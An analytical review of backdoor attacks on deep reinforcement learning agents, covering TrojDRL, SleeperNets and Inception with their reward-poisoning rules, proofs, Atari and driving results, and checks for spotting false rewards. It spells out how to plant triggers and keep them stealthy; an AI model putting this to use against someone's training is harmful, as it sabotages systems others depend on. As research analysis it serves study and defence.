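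Liu and colleagues tested the attack on PPO and DQN in three two-player Atari games, with and without a memory network (an LSTM). At a trigger rate of 3%, the success rate ranged from 31% for DQN without memory in Pong to 91% for PPO with memory in Boxing. The headline figure of over 90% applies only to the Boxing result, one of twelve cases. For every combination of game and algorithm, the network with memory was more vulnerable, which makes sense because the reward arrives some time after the moves that earned it.

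The attack also lowers the victim's score in clean play. In Pong, a PPO agent without memory scored 18.9 on average after normal training, but 15.3 after training against the malicious opponent at a 3% trigger rate and 12.2 at 5%. A victim with a normal agent for comparison could notice these losses of 19% and 35%, although Liu and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because the training curves look plausible. A 1% trigger rate barely lowered the score, and its success rate of 33% was about the same as at 3%.

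The opponent also has to keep count of its rewards and switch between behaviours, so it can't be just a neural network, and the victim must run some of the attacker's code. Unless the victim isolates that code from the rest of the training system, the attacker could gain far more access than the attack requires.

### Is the access realistic?

Liu and colleagues argue that anyone with the access that earlier attacks require would not need to attack. Vyas and colleagues add that an intruder would have to get into a secure system, understand private code and avoid detection.

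This objection is strongest when the attacker has broken into the victim's own training machine. Someone who can rewrite the agent's stored experience can probably also reach its finished weights, and InfrectroRL suggests that editing the weights is quicker. Poisoning the training data would still make sense if the victim retrains often.

The objection is much weaker when the attacker is an outsourced trainer, who has full access with the victim's consent but loses it on delivering the policy. A trojan lets the trainer keep some control afterwards. The trainer has less reason to keep the poisoning rate low, because the victim isn't watching. The main constraint is that too much poisoning harms the policy's performance when the trigger is absent. Very low poisoning rates matter more for attackers who risk being caught during training.

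The objection doesn't apply to malicious simulators and opponents, since the victim brings them into training voluntarily. The opponent attack works only where the agent trains with other agents, so it can't be used in single-player games like Breakout.

It is hard to judge how likely any of this is in practice. Vyas and colleagues cite real supply-chain attacks, including a malicious Python package that replaced a genuine PyTorch dependency. Those cases show that attackers can get compromised code onto developers' machines, but none involved a trojan in a reinforcement learning agent.

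## Fixed reward poisoning

An attacker who can overwrite rewards still has to decide which numbers to write. The simplest rule uses the same two numbers throughout training. If s̃ is a triggered state and a⁺ the target action, the agent receives:

- +c if it takes a⁺ in s̃
- −c if it takes any other action in s̃

Here c is a positive constant that the attacker picks before training starts. In fixed reward poisoning, which Rathbun and colleagues call static, the false reward replaces the genuine one. It depends only on whether the agent took the target action, not on the state, the stage of training or later events in the episode, so an inner-loop attacker can apply the rule immediately.

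TrojDRL is the original example. Kiourti and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and set c = 1, the top of that range.

### One altered step in TrojDRL

TrojDRL alters steps at regular intervals. Each altered step goes like this:

1. The game produces a screen, and the attacker stamps a grey 3 × 3 patch on its top left corner.
2. The agent picks an action for the stamped screen, and the critic estimates the value of the same stamped screen.
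3. A strong attacker replaces the action, using the target action one time and some other action the next. A weak attacker leaves the action alone.
4. The game, which the patch does not affect, carries out the action.
5. The attacker overwrites the reward with +1 if the action was the target action and −1 if it was not.
6. At the end of the batch, the learning algorithm computes returns and advantages from the recorded rewards and updates the actor and the critic as usual.

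The first step stamps the patch onto the input s using the formula s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ. The mask m is 1 at the patch's nine pixels and 0 elsewhere, Δ holds the shade of grey, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In the 2019 version, Kiourti and colleagues stamp only the latest of the four frames, so they change nine of the 28,224 numbers in the network's input.

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 2 to both the stamped screen and the next screen, γ = 0.99, and the genuine reward is 0. The true advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, so the update would hardly change the policy. A false reward of +1 makes the advantage 0.98, and a false reward of −1 makes it −1.02. If a strong attacker has replaced the action, the algorithm adjusts the replacement's probability as if the agent had chosen it.

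The false reward also changes the returns of earlier steps, as in the three-step episode in the first section. The return of the step just before the altered one changes by 0.99. This side effect is rare at low poisoning rates.

### Why the other actions have to lose reward

Kiourti and colleagues argue that the attacker must keep the value of the triggered state low as well as reward the target action. Otherwise, the critic's value estimate comes to include any extra reward that doesn't depend on the action, and the advantage disappears (see the first section).

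The attack would therefore fail if it rewarded every action with +1 in triggered states. It would also fail if it always forced the target action and rewarded it with +1, because the critic would receive only +1 rewards in those states.

The −1 prevents this. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, and ignore everything that happens after that step. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is what a well-trained critic predicts. The advantages are then:

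- target action: 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p)
- any other action: −1 − (2p − 1) = −2p

These are 1.5 and −0.5 when the agent takes the target action 25% of the time, and 0.02 and −1.98 when it does so 99% of the time. As the agent learns the trojan, the bonus for taking the target action nearly disappears, while the penalty for taking any other action grows to almost 2.

Kiourti and colleagues tested this on Breakout by training one agent with the full rule and another without the −1 for other actions. The attack succeeded only with the negative reward, which they call critical for installing the trojan.

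The value argument fully explains the failure only if every triggered step in that run earned +1. The description of the run doesn't rule out that the agent also took other actions on triggered steps and kept their genuine rewards. Most steps in Breakout earn nothing, so the target action's reward would then have been higher than the others' by about 1 instead of 2. Altering more steps might have made up for this weaker signal. Kiourti and colleagues report no run that tests this, so their experiment shows that dropping the −1 weakens the attack at the number of steps they altered, but not that an attack without it is impossible.

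The pseudocode in both versions of the paper contradicts the prose. Line 14 of Algorithm 1 calls the function that overwrites the reward only "if time to poison and" the action equals the target action. The function, defined in Algorithm 3, has a branch that assigns −1 to other actions, but under this condition that branch could never run. The prose of both versions gives other actions −1, and Rathbun and colleagues describe the attack that way too, so the condition is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the printed algorithm would leave the genuine rewards in place for other actions and might reproduce the failed run.

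The −1 also makes the attack easier to detect. Kiourti and colleagues want the false rewards to stay within the normal range, and −1 is within their normalised range. But Breakout never deducts points, so a genuine reward of −1 cannot occur. With 20,000 altered steps, the strong attack would produce 10,000 rewards of −1, and a victim who logged rewards could find them all with a single search.

### Forcing the action or waiting for it

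Rathbun and colleagues consider it unnecessary to override the agent's actions. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues alternate rewards of +η and −η, where η is the smallest positive reward in the game. A weak version of their attack succeeded less often than the strong one, which they attribute to slower learning of the target action's advantage.

A small calculation helps reconcile the two views. Suppose again that the policy keeps one adjustable score per action, that the critic correctly predicts the average reward, and that nothing after the altered step matters. The table shows how much one altered step raises the target action's score on average, as a multiple of the learning rate.

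| Probability of the target action | Strong attack, +1 and −1 | Weak attack, +1 and −1 | Weak attack, +1 and a genuine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

For the weak attack, the formula is 2p(1 − p), because the agent's own choices determine how often each reward occurs. The strong attacker makes each reward occur half the time, so the result doesn't depend on p. Both attacks favour the same action, and in that sense Rathbun and colleagues are right that forcing actions adds nothing. However, the attacks work at different speeds, and the difference is large only when the agent rarely tries the target action.

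Breakout has four actions. If the agent starts out choosing evenly among them, the weak attack begins at 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the strong attack, which is consistent with the small difference between the two in most of the Atari results. With 18 equally likely actions, the most that an Atari game offers, the weak attack would begin at about 0.10. A trained agent may also strongly prefer another action on screens that look almost the same as the stamped one, which could make p far lower than an even split suggests.

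### Rewarding random actions

In the targeted attacks described so far, the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the agent to perform badly when the trigger is present. Kiourti and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that starts to steer at random.

To train an untargeted attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on the screen, replaces the agent's action with one drawn uniformly at random, and sets the reward to +1 regardless of the action. Rewarding every action equally would defeat a targeted attack, but here the attacker doesn't want any action to stand out.

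Kiourti and colleagues explain that the high reward makes the average action in a triggered state look like a good one. The update formula makes this more precise. If there are n actions and each random one has the same positive advantage A, then an altered step changes the score of action a, on average, in proportion to:

A × (1/n − π(a|s̃))

Any action that the agent takes more than 1/n of the time becomes less likely, and any action that it takes less often becomes more likely. The policy therefore moves towards a uniform distribution, as if the agent were imitating a random player. This effect lasts only while A is positive. As the critic learns to expect +1 in triggered states, A shrinks and the push towards randomness weakens. This may partly explain why untargeted attacks needed more altered steps than targeted ones.

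The same formula shows why the attacker has to control the actions. If the agent chose its own actions and always received +1, it would take each action with probability π(a|s̃) instead of 1/n, and the average change would be zero. Kiourti and colleagues list a weak untargeted attack among their threat models, but their algorithm always draws the action at random, which a weak attacker can't do. Their results also include only one kind of untargeted attack, so the evidence for untargeted trojans applies to the strong attacker.

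In Crazy Climber, the attack altered 80,000 states, and each of the nine actions came up about 8,900 times. On its own, the trained agent's spread of actions under the trigger is weak evidence of random behaviour, since agents often mix actions in ordinary play. The stronger evidence is that triggered agents scored little or lost lives sooner than normal ones.

### The Atari results of 2019 and 2020

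The conference version covers Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber, and the 2019 version also includes Pong. The victim agent in each game was trained on 80 million states with the close relative of A3C described earlier.

For targeted attacks, altering 20,000 states, or 0.025% of all training states, was enough in all five games to reach the 99% to 100% rate of target actions given earlier. Untargeted attacks needed between 80,000 and 320,000 altered states, depending on the game, which is at most 0.4% of the total. Each training run took about 2.4 hours on one machine with four graphics cards, so developing the attacks took little compute.

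These results established that a fixed reward can plant a reliable trojan in a deep reinforcement learning agent at a very low poisoning rate. They left a good deal open:

- All of the actions were button presses. Kiourti and colleagues thought that trojans in agents with continuous outputs were likely to be possible, but left them to future work.
- They attacked one family of learning algorithms, and only on games where the observation is an image and rewards fit between −1 and 1.
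- They chose the altered steps in advance, without regard to what the agent had already learned.
- They gave no proof that the rule would work on other tasks.

Continuous outputs are an obstacle for this rule because an agent that outputs real numbers will almost never produce an exact target value by chance. A weak attacker would therefore have almost nothing to reward. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *UNIDOOR* that altering actions is crucial in such tasks.

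### How large should c be?

Atari rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, so c = 1 is an obvious choice. Other tasks have no such convention, so the attacker has to guess. Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak version of TrojDRL against PPO on six tasks, with two values of c for each. The tasks were two Atari games, the highway and Bitcoin tasks, a racing game, and a simulated robot car that has to reach a goal. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the benign return ratio, averaged over three training runs.

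| Task | Lower c | Result | Higher c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 | 98.5% / 99.4% | 5 | 99.8% / 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 1 | 88.2% / 100% | 5 | 98.4% / 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.05 | 93.3% / 100% | 0.1 | 97.5% / 100% |
| Robot car | 0.5 | 71.7% / 78.2% | 1 | 86.7% / 81.3% |
| Highway merging | 30 | 17.3% / 95.3% | 40 | 57.2% / 91.4% |
| Car racing | 5 | 18.1% / 96.2% | 10 | 73.0% / 26.6% |

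The suitable values of c range from 0.1 or less to at least 40, so a value that works on one task is a poor guide to the next. The higher value made the attack more successful in every task, but in the racing game, doubling c reduced the agent's return on the clean task by almost three quarters, which no victim would overlook. That result clearly doesn't fit Rathbun and colleagues' statement that they picked the higher values as the largest that did not significantly damage clean return. The success rate in the racing game also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 46.7 percentage points, so the attack probably worked in some runs and failed in others.

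The Atari results carry over to PPO, and the main source for this is *SleeperNets*. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* reports success rates of 98.5% on Breakout and 88.2% on Q*bert, but these figures and their standard deviations are identical to the ones Rathbun and colleagues reported for c = 1 in 2024, so they most likely come from the same runs rather than a replication. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* also adds two games, with success rates of 95.7% on Frogger and 98.6% on Pacman.

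Even on Atari, the fixed rule can fail when too few training steps are altered. When Cui and colleagues altered only 0.002% to 0.003% of steps, about a tenth of the original rate, TrojDRL still reached 99% on Pong but only 27% on Breakout, 35% on Q*bert and 16% on Space Invaders. The puzzlingly low TrojDRL figures from Vyas and colleagues in the previous section are close to these on Pong, Breakout and Q*bert, and the benign return ratios match almost exactly in all four games. A very low poisoning rate would therefore explain the low figures better than a fault in the attack.

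Ma and colleagues tested the choice of c more broadly by training agents with a range of fixed rewards on 38 trojans they designed across six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. They scored each agent by the harmonic mean of its performance on the clean task and on the trojan, which is high only if the agent does well on both. The scores rose and fell with the reward, some attacks failed outright, and no single value worked for all of the tasks. A larger false reward tended to raise the attack's success and lower performance on the clean task. An attacker who uses a fixed reward therefore has to find a workable value for each task, usually by training several agents. An attacker with only one chance to interfere with the victim's training can't run this search on the victim itself.

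## Adaptive reward poisoning

In the 2024 paper that introduced SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues proved that no value of c makes a fixed reward work on every task. For any c and any poisoning rate β, they construct one task where the agent doesn't learn the target action and another where it no longer plays the clean task optimally.

### When survival is worth more than the bonus

In the first task, the agent begins in the state Start. The target action a⁺ ends the episode. The other action, a₁, leads to the state Survive, where the agent stays forever and earns c at every step. In the proof, the task's own reward is the same size as the attacker's bonus, so the agent earns c in Survive whether or not the trigger is present.

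Suppose the trigger appears in Start. The target action earns +c and nothing afterwards. The other action costs c, but the agent then earns c at every later step. Rathbun and colleagues calculate its return as

−c + (c + γc + γ²c + …) = c/(1 − γ) − c

This is larger than c whenever γ is above 1/2.

The sum starts one step too early. The first survival reward arrives one step after the penalty, so it should be discounted by γ. The return is then γc/(1 − γ) − c, and the threshold on γ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Rathbun and colleagues start the sum one step later in a similar 2025 counterexample. The conclusion holds either way, because most deep reinforcement learning uses a γ of around 0.99. At that value, a₁ returns 98c and the target action returns c.

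An attacker might reply that a bigger c would solve the problem, since a real task's rewards don't grow with the attacker's. Suppose that surviving pays 1 per step instead of c. The target action then wins if

2c > γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − β + βc)

The right-hand side includes βc because the trigger also appears in Survive, where the agent collects the bonus. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, the attacker needs a c above 65. If γ rises to 0.999, no c is large enough, because raising c by 1 adds 2 to the left-hand side and about 5 to the right.

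### When bonuses make a detour worthwhile

In the other task, the agent chooses between a fast path and a slow path to the same finish, where it earns a reward of c. The fast path has one intermediate state and the slow path has two. Discounting makes the fast path better in the clean task, where its return is γ²c and the slow path's is γ³c.

During a fixed-reward attack, each intermediate state contains the trigger with probability β. An agent that has learned the trojan takes the target action there and collects +c. The expected returns become:

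- fast path: γβc + γ²c
- slow path: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The slow path wins when β + γ is greater than 1, or in other words when γ > 1 − β. If the attacker alters one step in 200, β is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.995. Taking c = 1:

| γ | Fast path | Slow path | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.980 | Fast path |
| 0.999 | 1.003 | 1.007 | Slow path |

At the more common γ of 0.99, the attacker would have to alter more than 1% of steps to cause this failure.

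In this example, an agent that takes the slow path with γ = 0.999 loses only 0.1% of its clean return, which no victim would notice. The attack fails the formal requirement that the agent still play optimally, but it might well be stealthy in practice.

A small change to the task makes the damage much worse. Suppose the agent can wait indefinitely before finishing, and the target action is to wait. With γ = 0.999 and β = 0.005, waiting forever has an expected return of about 5c from bonuses, compared with c for finishing immediately. The agent would never finish, so its clean return would be zero.

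With genuine rewards of 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, c must be above 65 in the survival task but below about 2 in the two-path task. No fixed reward would work in a task that contained both situations. A similar conflict may have occurred in the racing game in the previous section, where doubling c made TrojDRL more successful but ruined the agent's driving.

### A false reward that cancels the future

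Rathbun and colleagues' solution is to set the false reward according to what the agent can expect to earn next. Let V be the value of a state under the agent's current policy in the poisoned task, and let s′ be the next state. The adaptive rule changes rewards in two places:

- In a triggered state, the agent receives 1 − γV(s′) for the target action and −γV(s′) for any other action.
- On the step that leads into a triggered state, the genuine reward r becomes r − γV(s̃′) + γV(s′). Here s̃′ is the triggered state and s′ is the same state without the trigger.

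All other rewards stay unchanged. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* later describes a general trojan attack in which the attacker alters rewards "into and out of triggered states". TrojDRL's fixed rule changes only the reward for the action taken in the triggered state.

Subtracting γV(s′) cancels the agent's future return, leaving only the 1 or 0 for its choice of action. In the survival task with a genuine reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the Survive state has a value of 100. Choosing a₁ in the triggered Start state therefore gives an immediate reward of −99 and a discounted future return of +99, for a total of 0, compared with 1 for the target action.

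The reward correction on the step before the trigger subtracts the value of reaching the triggered state and adds back the value that state would have had without the trigger. The agent in the two-path task therefore gains nothing by detouring through extra triggered states, and the fast path stays best at any poisoning rate.

The rule is adaptive because V depends on the policy. As the agent gets better at the clean task, its expected return rises, and the attacker has to subtract more to cancel it.

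### The proof

Lemma 1 is that the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. The proof takes one line. Write 1[a = a⁺] for a number that is 1 if a is the target action and 0 otherwise, and take the average E over possible next states:

V(s̃) = Σₐ π(a|s̃) · E[1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′)] = π(a⁺|s̃)

The two γV(s′) terms cancel, which leaves the probability of the target action. Theorem 1 follows. A probability can't exceed 1, so a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action in them.

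By Lemma 2, any policy has the same value in ordinary states whether or not the attacker is poisoning the task. The correction on the step before a triggered state makes moving into that state worth exactly as much as moving into its ordinary version, so the values in ordinary states obey the same equations as in the clean task. The largest difference between the two sets of values is then at most γ times itself, so it must be zero when γ is below 1. It follows that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the clean task (Theorem 2).

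Unusually, the false rewards in these theorems depend on the current policy, so the policies being compared each face different rewards. "Optimal" doesn't have quite its normal meaning here, and a result about optimal policies might not show much about how an agent learns them.

In triggered states, the rule also pushes the policy toward the target action at every stage of training, on any task. Let p be the current probability of the target action in a triggered state. The target action always has an expected return of 1 and the others have 0, so their advantages are 1 − p and −p, and a policy-gradient update increases p. In ordinary states, the advantages are the same as in clean training.

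The earlier calculations for TrojDRL had to ignore everything after the altered step. With the adaptive rule, those later events actually have no effect on the result.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantees depend on four assumptions, and some cost the attacker more than others.

- Triggered states never occur in the clean task. If they did, the genuine and false reward rules would conflict. This limits the attacker to patterns that don't arise in normal play, and a victim who checks for impossible observations might notice them. On the robot-car task, for example, the trigger makes the car's sensors report four vases around it, although the task has only one.
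- The trigger function is invertible, meaning that each triggered state comes from exactly one ordinary state. A patch that covers part of the screen can break this assumption by hiding the only difference between two states. The cost is small because the attacker sees the original state before adding the trigger and never has to work backwards. The agent doesn't need to tell the two states apart either, since the target action is the same in both.
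- The attacker knows V exactly. In reality the attacker has to estimate it from recorded rewards, and a single episode can be a poor guide to the average.
- The learner finds an optimal policy. A real network may not, particularly as it has to respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. In the image-based tasks, a triggered observation differs from the ordinary one in at most 144 of almost 30,000 numbers.

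The theorems also hold for any β below 1, including 0, so an attacker can't use them to determine how many steps to alter. That number matters a lot in practice. On the highway task, a version of SleeperNets that altered 0.1% of steps had a success rate of only 1.1%.

### SleeperNets step by step

SleeperNets is the practical version of the adaptive rule. It needs outer-loop access because the attacker estimates V from what happened later in the same episode.

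After the agent finishes an episode, the attacker picks a random share β of its steps. For each chosen step t, the attacker adds up the discounted rewards recorded from step t + 1 onwards and uses the total, V̂(sₜ₊₁), as an estimate of the next state's value. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate. The attacker then stamps the trigger on the observation and sets the reward to

±c − αγV̂(sₜ₊₁)

with a plus sign for the target action and a minus sign for any other. Finally, the attacker corrects the reward of step t − 1 and lets the victim's algorithm learn from the altered episode.

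The attacker chooses a constant c, which works as in TrojDRL, and a weight α, which controls how much of the future return the attacker cancels. In the experiments, α ranges from 0 to 1. Rathbun and colleagues expect a larger α to strengthen the attack but perhaps make it harder for the network to generalise.

The three-step episode from the first section had rewards of 1, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the attacker alters the middle step with c = 1 and α = 1. The recorded return from the last step is 1, so the false reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the agent took the target action. The return from the middle step is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. If the agent took another action, the false reward is −1.9 and the return is −1.

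The attacker adjusts the first reward to keep the first step's return at its original value of 1.81. In the target-action case, the middle reward rose by 0.1, so the attacker lowers the first reward by 0.9 × 0.1, from 1 to 0.91. In the other case, the middle reward fell by 1.9, so the attacker raises the first reward by 0.9 × 1.9, from 1 to 2.71.

The algorithm as printed would not do this. In both the preprint and the conference version, Rathbun and colleagues give the corrected reward as rₜ₋₁ − γrₜ + γV̂(sₜ), where rₜ is the new, false reward. In the target-action case, this sets the first reward to 1.72 and its return to 2.62. The formula leaves out the rewards expected after the altered step, so the return is too high by γ²V̂(sₜ₊₁), or 0.81 here. Their 2025 paper instead subtracts γ times the change in the altered reward, which gives the right answer. The 2024 formula may be a misprint,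 but if the experiments used it, Lemma 2 would not strictly apply to them.

The three-step example makes α look unimportant, because the future is worth the same whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that the target action ends the episode while another action leads to a state worth 10, still with c = 1 and γ = 0.9:

| α | Return for the target action | Return for the other action |
|---|---|---|
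| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Cancelling half of the future value isn't enough here. In general, the target action has the higher value if 2c is larger than (1 − α)γ times the future value that the agent gives up by taking it. An attacker can therefore compensate for a smaller α with a larger c, and at α = 1 any positive c should be enough.

The noise in the Monte Carlo estimate cancels if the victim's algorithm also sums rewards to the end of the episode, because it adds back exactly the rewards that the attacker subtracted. If the algorithm uses the critic's estimate for part of the future reward, as the actor-critic methods in the first section do, the noise cancels only approximately.

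### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets against PPO agents on the six tasks described earlier, with three training runs per setting. They compared it with TrojDRL-W, the weak version of TrojDRL, and BadRL-M, a version of BadRL that uses a handmade trigger instead of an optimised one. Neither baseline could override the agent's actions. The limit on altered steps was 0.03% for the two Atari games, 0.005% for Bitcoin trading and 0.5% for the other three tasks.

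To measure attack success, they recorded a normal episode, stamped the trigger on every observation and calculated the probability of the target action. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the benign return ratio, capped at 100%.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
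| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Robot car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway merging | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

SleeperNets had the highest success rate on every task and kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. Its lead over TrojDRL-W was negligible on the Atari games but large on highway merging and car racing.

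The table reports each attack's best result, which somewhat favors SleeperNets because it was tested with more settings. TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M were each tested with two values of c per task, while SleeperNets was tested with six settings on most tasks, combining two values of c with three of α. On the robot-car task, all six SleeperNets settings reached 100% success, but their benign return ratios ranged from 73.6% to 96.5%, and the table shows the highest. TrojDRL-W's two settings had ratios of 78.2% and 81.3%. The standard deviations for this task range from about 25 to 51 percentage points, which is too large to conclude that SleeperNets is stealthier there.

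The robot-car result in the table comes from a run with α = 0, meaning the attacker didn't cancel any of the future return. The highway result apparently does too, since Rathbun and colleagues report full success with α = 0 at the larger values of c. On both tasks, SleeperNets beat TrojDRL-W without the term that the theory relies on for attack success.

The earlier highway test also used α = 0, and SleeperNets had the highest success rate at every reward size. Its success rate was 83.6% with c = 10 and 100% with c = 50, compared with 4.3% and 56.7% for TrojDRL-W.

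The survival argument can't explain why TrojDRL-W did so poorly on that task. In the 2025 experiments by Rathbun and colleagues, clean highway episodes earn a total reward of only about 15, so future rewards could hardly outweigh the 100-point gap between rewards of +50 and −50. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difference to outer-loop access, but no experiment separates the effect of the attack's timing from that of its correction of the previous step.

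### How much the adaptive term adds

The runs with different values of α show the effect of cancelling future return more directly. It made no difference on Breakout and the robot-car task, where every setting reached a 100% success rate. The success rates for the other four tasks are below, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | c | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | 5 | 23.2% (4.0) | 29.1% (8.5) | 97.1% (3.7) |
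| Car racing | 10 | 22.3% (4.7) | 73.7% (45.6) | 100% (0.2) |
| Highway merging | 5 | 28.5% (22.2) | 33.1% (56.5) | 33.5% (57.7) |
| Highway merging | 10 | 83.5% (9.1) | 78.0% (38.0) | 99.3% (1.2) |
| Q*bert | 1 | 76.2% (41.2) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Q*bert | 5 | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.05 | 100% (0) | 66.7% (57.7) | 100% (0) |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.1 | 99.9% (0.2) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

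Car racing is the clearest case for the adaptive term. Success rises from 22–23% to 97–100% at both values of c, and both the low and high rates vary little between runs. The task also resembles the survival example because a wrong turn can easily make the car spin out, and the agent then loses the reward it would have earned by driving on. The clean return stays at 97% or more of normal with α = 1, so the higher success rate does not substantially worsen the agent's driving.

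The evidence from the other tasks is weaker because each setting had only three runs, so a single failure can make a setting look much worse than it is. Most of the large standard deviations come from runs that either worked or failed outright. On Bitcoin trading with α = 0.5, the mean of 66.7% and standard deviation of 57.7 points mean that two runs reached 100% and one reached 0%. That failure was probably bad luck, since every run worked at α = 0 and α = 1. Q*bert with c = 1 and α = 0 also had two complete successes and one run at about 29%.

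The highway results also depart from the theory. With α = 1, the size of c shouldn't matter, yet the attack worked in only one run out of three with c = 5 and in all three with c = 10. A larger bonus presumably helps a real network learn the trojan from few and noisy examples, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the proof. Rathbun and colleagues describe SleeperNets as very stable with respect to α and c on most tasks, but say that some tasks need more tuning. An attacker still has to search for good settings, although this is easier than with a fixed reward.

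Some attacks still use fixed rewards. *TooBadRL*, from 2025, replaces the reward for the target action with a preset high value, such as the largest reward seen in an initial period of training. This matches the bonus to the task's reward scale, but the bonus doesn't change as the agent improves. *UNIDOOR*, from the same year, adjusts its rewards during training.

Rathbun and colleagues say the main limitation of their attack is the size of the false rewards, which can grow without limit. In the survival task, where every genuine reward is 0 or 1, the false reward for the wrong action is −99 at γ = 0.99 and −999 at γ = 0.999. A victim who scans the rewards for outliers would find these easily. The attacker can shrink the false rewards by reducing α, but in the racing game with c = 10, halving α made one run in three fail.

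## Rewards kept within bounds or left untouched

SleeperNets' false rewards can be large enough to reveal the attack. In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues therefore asked what an attacker can do if every false reward must fall between L and U, the lowest and highest rewards the task itself gives.

A victim can enforce this limit with one line of code that flags any reward below L or above U. The check raises no false alarms, because genuine rewards can't fall outside that range. On Q*bert, where training rewards run from 0 to 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to +6, so the check would catch both.

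Clipping rewards to the task's range raises no alarm, but it turns the +6 into 1 and the −5 into 0. It only helps if it happens after the attacker's edit. Atari code usually clips each reward as it leaves the game, before an outer-loop attacker edits the stored steps. This probably explains why TrojDRL did better on Q*bert in 2024 with c = 5 than with c = 1. If the victim's code had clipped the false rewards, the two settings would have been the same attack.

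### When the largest allowed reward is too small

A variant of the survival task shows how the limit hinders the attacker. The agent begins in Start. The target action a⁺ ends the episode with no reward. The other action, a, leads to Prosper, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step thereafter. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from choosing a in Start is γ/(1 − γ) = 99.

When the trigger appears in Start, the attacker can reward the target action a⁺ with at most 1 and the alternative a with no less than 0. The target action is then worth 1 and the alternative 99. SleeperNets would need a reward of −99 to cancel the alternative's future return, but the limit raises this to 0, as it does TrojDRL's −c. The two attacks become identical here, and both fail whenever γ is above 1/2.

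False rewards within the range [L, U] can favour the target action by at most U − L at the altered step. If taking the target action reduces future return by more than that, the agent learns to avoid it.

### Why forcing the action doesn't help

TrojDRL's strong attacker can make the agent take the target action a⁺ during training. Rathbun and colleagues model this as an override that happens with probability ρ in triggered states. The action value Q(s, a⁺) is the expected return after a⁺, whether the agent or the attacker chose it, so it is 1 for every ρ. The alternative action still has a value of 99.

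Forcing the target action can even backfire. This happens in the simplified model used earlier to compare strong and weak attackers if rewards of 1 and 99 replace +1 and −1, respectively. If the agent takes the target action 1% of the time, an altered step lowers that action's score by an average of 0.97 times the learning rate. If the attacker forces the target action on half of the altered steps, the average drop is 24.5 times the learning rate, so the agent learns to avoid the action about 25 times faster.

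*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks without a trigger, where the attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy in every state. It proves that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing only the rewards fails on some tasks, and so does changing only the actions. Changing both works against any learner that improves at close to the best possible rate. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker secretly carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. To the learner, every non-target action then appears to lead to the same states as the target action but with a lower reward.

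This differs from forcing in TrojDRL, where the recorded action is the one actually taken. Here, the attacker instead benefits from a mismatch between the recorded action and the action that produced the consequences.

### Inception

Rathbun and colleagues use such a mismatch to make the target action look good. Suppose the agent, seeing a clean Start, chose a and went on to Prosper. After the episode, the attacker makes three edits to the stored step:

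- add the trigger to the observation
- change the recorded action from a to a⁺
- set the reward to 1

The network then trains on an experience that records the trigger, the target action a⁺ and a transition to Prosper. The return is 1 + 99 = 100, compared with 99 for a. The agent never took a⁺ at that step, so it does not learn from this experience that a⁺ ends the episode, as it still will after deployment.

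The formal version is a poisoned decision process that differs from the clean one in two ways. If the agent takes a⁺ in a triggered state, the environment responds as if it had taken the best action for the underlying clean state. Other actions keep their own consequences. The attacker also adds a bonus for a⁺ and a penalty for everything else, both as large as the range permits. If r is the genuine reward and r̂ the reward one step earlier, the agent receives:

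- min[r + (r̂ − L)/γ, U] for the target action
- max[r − (U − r̂)/γ, L] for any other action

As in SleeperNets, the attacker wants to leave the return of the previous step unchanged, so a bonus of b requires lowering the previous reward, r̂, by γb. That reward can't fall below the lower bound L, so b can't exceed (r̂ − L)/γ. Similarly, a penalty requires raising the previous reward, which can't exceed the upper bound U, so the penalty is at most (U − r̂)/γ.

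### What the theorems guarantee

By Theorem 1, the target action is optimal in every triggered state, whatever the agent's policy. Taking it has the same consequences as taking the best action, plus a bonus, while every other action has its own consequences minus a penalty.

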